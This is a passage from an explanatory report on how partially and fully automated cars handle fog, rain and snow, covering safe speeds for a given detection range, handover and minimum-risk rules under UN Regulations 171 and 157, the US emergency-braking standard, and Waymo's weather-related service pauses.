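where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a range of 50 m, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a wet road (5 m/s²), the square root is 4.72 seconds. The speed is then 5 × (4.72 − 1.5), or 16.1 m/s, which is 58 km/h. The table gives the highest speed for other ranges, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds for the machine and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² on packed snow:

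| Detection range | Driver, wet road | Machine, wet road | Driver, packed snow | Machine, packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 36 km/h | 49 km/h | 29 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 50 m | 58 km/h | 72 km/h | 45 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 100 m | 90 km/h | 105 km/h | 68 km/h | 76 km/h |
| 150 m | 115 km/h | 131 km/h | 86 km/h | 94 km/h |

The machine's speeds are safe only if the system brakes hard as soon as it detects the obstacle. In partial automation, the driver has to be able to stop when the system misses something, so the driver's columns are the better guide. R is then the distance at which the driver can see the hazard.

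For the machine, R should be the distance within which the detector finds nearly every obstacle. This is shorter than the greatest distance at which it sometimes finds one. In the Ingolstadt fog hall, most detectors lost the dummy car at 29 to 45 m. On a wet road, those distances would allow at most 53 to 68 km/h, and a pedestrian in dark clothes would require a lower speed.

Overestimating the detection range is dangerous. Suppose the system assumes it can detect a stopped car at 100 m and drives at 105 km/h, but it only detects the car at 50 m. On a wet road, it would hit the car at about 80 km/h.

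Slowing down also takes time. A car that enters a fog bank at 100 km/h and brakes gently at 2 m/s² travels 93 m before it reaches 72 km/h. If its detection range drops to 50 m at the edge of the fog, the car is going too fast for all of those 93 m. To avoid this, it has to start slowing before it reaches the fog, which requires a warning from a weather service, a roadside sensor or a car farther ahead.

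### Slowing down with traffic behind

A car that slows in fog may be hit from behind by a faster car. Suppose a car is doing 58 km/h on a wet motorway and the driver behind, doing 100 km/h, notices it only at 50 m. That driver needs about 31 m of the gap to match its speed, which leaves 19 m. At 130 km/h, the driver would need 70 m and would hit the slower car while still going about 51 km/h faster.

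A stationary car is in much greater danger. The driver doing 100 km/h would use up most of the 50 m reacting and hit it at 94 km/h. But a driver who does not slow down in the fog would also hit a stopped vehicle ahead at 94 km/h. The traffic behind is therefore a good reason to slow gradually rather than to keep going at 100 km/h.

A car can slow gradually without being hit from behind, even with the short gaps common in fog. In the simulator study by Saffarian and colleagues, drivers followed about 26 m behind a car doing 80 km/h. If the car in front slows to 58 km/h and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 9 m. But in a long line of cars, each driver may brake a little harder than the one in front, so a gentle slowdown at the front can become emergency braking farther back.

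Engineers call this effect string instability, and UN rule-makers have taken it into account. In 2021, a group met to discuss automated motorway driving at higher speeds. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations, the group was working on smooth driving that avoids string instability, and on ways to adapt speed when the detection range or the brakes are impaired. Regulation No. 171 also requires braking to stay manageable for surrounding traffic, unless harder braking is needed for safety.

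A car can make itself easier to notice by switching on its rear fog lamps. Motorway signs that lower the speed limit also help, because they slow all the traffic and reduce the differences in speed between vehicles.

### Warning the driver and handing over

Under Regulation No. 171, a system that detects that it is approaching one of its operating limits must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the clause does not define in seconds. If the system detects that it has crossed a limit, it must switch to stand-by and notify the driver immediately. In a fog bank, the driver could then lose steering assistance just when the lane becomes hard to see. The regulation therefore requires the assistance to end in a controllable way. If the car begins to drift over a lane marking as the system reaches its limits, the steering support must continue as far as possible.

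A Level 3 system needs more time to hand over because its driver may be doing something else. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels 361 m. If fog triggers the takeover request, the car may have to cover that distance in the fog before the driver takes over. It should therefore slow to a speed that fits its detection range before or while it makes the request.

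Handing over to the driver is a good response when only the camera is impaired, for example by ice on its part of the windscreen. Fog also impairs the driver's view, and drivers in the Newcastle takeover experiment often saw the obstacle late. Including the reason in the takeover request ("dense fog, slow down") would probably help, as would slowing the car before handing over and leaving automatic emergency braking (AEB) on. These suggestions are inferences, because the experiment used only one kind of request.

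The driver also needs to be watching the road when fog begins. Regulation No. 171 requires the system to warn drivers no more than five seconds after they look away. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may take up to 13 more seconds to start bringing the car to a stop. Makers can set shorter times, but the limits don't change with visibility. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 m in five seconds, nearly three times the distance at which a driver could see a large dark object in fog with 50 m visibility.

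### Staying off or stopping

Staying off is the simplest response for a partially automated system, because the driver is already in control of the car. This requires a reliable check of conditions before the system starts. Regulation No. 171 bars a system from becoming active if it has detected that it is outside its boundaries.

In patchy fog, the system could switch on and off every few seconds and leave the driver unsure who is steering. The regulation requires makers to prevent such rapid changes. They can do this with two thresholds. For example, the system could switch off when its detection range falls below 100 m and become available again only when the range rises above 150 m.

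Automatic emergency braking (AEB) should usually stay on in fog, heavy rain and snow, because even an impaired system catches some hazards that the driver misses. The US standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, bars manufacturers from giving drivers a general off switch. It makes exceptions for cases such as police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive, but not for weather.

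A car without an available driver may have to stop. Regulation No. 157 calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and switches on its hazard lights. Stopping on a hard shoulder or in a lay-by is much safer than stopping in a lane, but the car must still be able to detect obstacles on the way there. In thick fog, driving slowly to the next exit may be safer than stopping immediately, provided the car can stay slow enough to brake in time.

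Robotaxis have caused problems by stopping in traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to steer around them, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city. Fog caused neither incident, but it would have made the stationary cars much harder to avoid.

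### The American braking standard

The US standard for AEB in cars and light trucks requires braking for vehicles ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h and for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, but only under its test conditions. Those conditions are a dry road with very good grip, clean sensors, a temperature between 0 and 40 °C, and no rain, snow, fog or smoke. The daylight tests also exclude driving towards a low sun. Read literally, the standard would allow a car whose AEB never worked in rain.

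The standard does cover bad weather in one respect. The system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including any loss of performance caused solely by "sensor obstructions", and must light a dashboard warning if it finds one. Ice on the camera window clearly counts as an obstruction. Fog 50 m ahead does not obstruct the sensor in the ordinary sense, so the standard probably doesn't require a warning for it unless the system lowers its own performance in response.

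NHTSA has proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking standard from 1 September 2029 to 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although Land Line and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describe the extension as decided. Boursorama reports that the carmakers' association is also suing to block the standard, which it calls practically impossible to meet with available technology.

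The proposal would add procedures to verify that automatic emergency braking can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, according to FenderBender. If those procedures include a blocked camera, they would be a useful test of whether the system can detect that its camera is impaired. The braking tests would still take place in dry, clear conditions.

The United States has no federal safety standard for how partial automation must perform in bad weather, so the limits of these systems appear mainly in owner's manuals. NHTSA can act through defect investigations, such as the one into Tesla.

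### UN rules, ratings and engineering standards

Under Regulation No. 171, the manufacturer sets the weather limits for partial automation. It must describe each limit, how the system detects it and what happens if the system stays active beyond it. It may also declare a limit that the system cannot detect, if it convinces the approval authority that the system remains safe.

A maker could reasonably argue that drivers will notice a dense fog bank without the system's help, but the argument is weaker for haze that thickens slowly. Even drivers who notice the fog may not be able to see a stopped car. A separate clause limits the system's speed to the driver's setting or the speed limit, with no adjustment for visibility.

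The regulation also requires makers to explain the system's boundaries to owners in plain language and free of charge. According to its text, neither the rule nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material. The regulation has been amended since 2024 (United Nations, 2025).

Regulation No. 157 goes further for automated driving. It first applied to motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* summarises proposed changes to raise that limit to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, the system must have a forward detection range of at least 46 m. By the formula above, an automatic system needs 36 m to stop from that speed on a wet road, which leaves a margin of 10 m.

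The regulation also requires the system to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its range, for example by slowing down, handing over to the driver or staying off. Approval tests take place in conditions where the system can be active. A maker that rules out heavy rain therefore need not show that the car can drive in it, but must explain how the system responds when heavy rain begins.

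UN negotiators have also drafted general rules for automated driving, which they aimed to complete in 2026. The drafts rely heavily on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe in the conditions it is designed for (its ODD). Auditors examine this argument, which can cover far more kinds of weather than a few track tests can. Its value depends on whether the auditors ask for measured detection ranges in fog and snow.

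Euro NCAP has long run its car-to-car braking tests on a dry track, with no precipitation and visibility above 1 km. The track study of its 2026 robustness layers, described earlier, included no fog, rain or snow either. A high rating is therefore not evidence that a car brakes well in fog.

China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for partial automation in September 2025. The draft includes track tests, drives on public roads and a review of the maker's documents. A road drive shows how the system performs in that day's weather, so it can't replace a test at a known visibility.

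ISO 21448, an international engineering standard, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misses a car in fog. Engineers using the standard look for conditions that could trigger such a failure, estimate the risk, and then improve the system or restrict its use. The standard doesn't specify a required visibility range or a maximum miss rate, so two makers can follow it and set different limits.

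| Rule or test | What it covers | Does it prescribe a test in fog, rain or snow? | Who sets the weather limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standard No. 127 | Automatic emergency braking | No, it excludes them | The standard applies only in dry, clear conditions |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Partial automation | No | The maker, subject to approval |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | No | The maker, subject to approval |
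| Euro NCAP braking tests | Ratings for car buyers | No, the tests are dry and clear | The ratings do not assess them |
| ISO 21448 | How engineers analyse risk | No | The maker |

Tests are lacking partly because natural fog changes from minute to minute, and a regulator must be able to fail a car on a result that another laboratory can reproduce. But the Ingolstadt fog hall and AAA's windscreen spray suggest that a low-speed test in fog with 50 m visibility, or a braking test with a wet windscreen, would be feasible.

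### Robotaxis and suspended service

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but its operator can keep the whole fleet off the road. Waymo did this twice in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. On 18 November it stopped the service around 11 a.m. after heavy rain flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one Waymo car temporarily blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded road. Waymo told customers in its app that the service would return when road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

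The second pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected storms and coastal flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* quotes the company as saying, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." The reports attribute both pauses to rain and flooding and do not mention poor camera visibility. Flooding can be a hazard even when the car detects every vehicle around it, because it can still misjudge the depth of the water ahead.

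Waymo had met the same problem earlier in the year. On 20 April, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek, and the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). It tightened its weather limits and began work on further software safeguards. In May, another empty car got stuck in deep water in Atlanta. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*.

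The Atlanta case shows the weakness of relying on forecasts. Suspending service works well for a storm that meteorologists expect a day ahead, but less well for a cloudburst over a few streets. Fog banks can be just as local, so the cars still need to recognise poor conditions themselves and have a safe way to stop. *Are self-driving cars safe to manoeuvre coastal B.C.'s rainy roads?* (Gordon, 2026) describes real-time weather mapping that can help Waymo's cars avoid roads with flash flooding. Similar maps could direct cars around fog if enough vehicles reported it.

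Waymo says its cars can drive in heavy rain, but that it may pause the service in intense rain or when flash floods are possible. It has not published a comparable limit for fog, such as a minimum visibility range. Its position on snow is also unclear. In 2025 the company described its experience of driving in snow, and in September 2026 it launched a service in Denver. But in November the Los Angeles Times reported that it was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions.

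For now, Waymo's cars also stay off freeways, where driving in fog requires the longest detection range. California barred them from its freeways in November 2026 after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every state.

Makers of privately owned cars cannot keep them off the road by suspending a service. They could remotely switch off partial automation in areas with dense fog, but owners could still drive there by hand, with the same poor view of the road.
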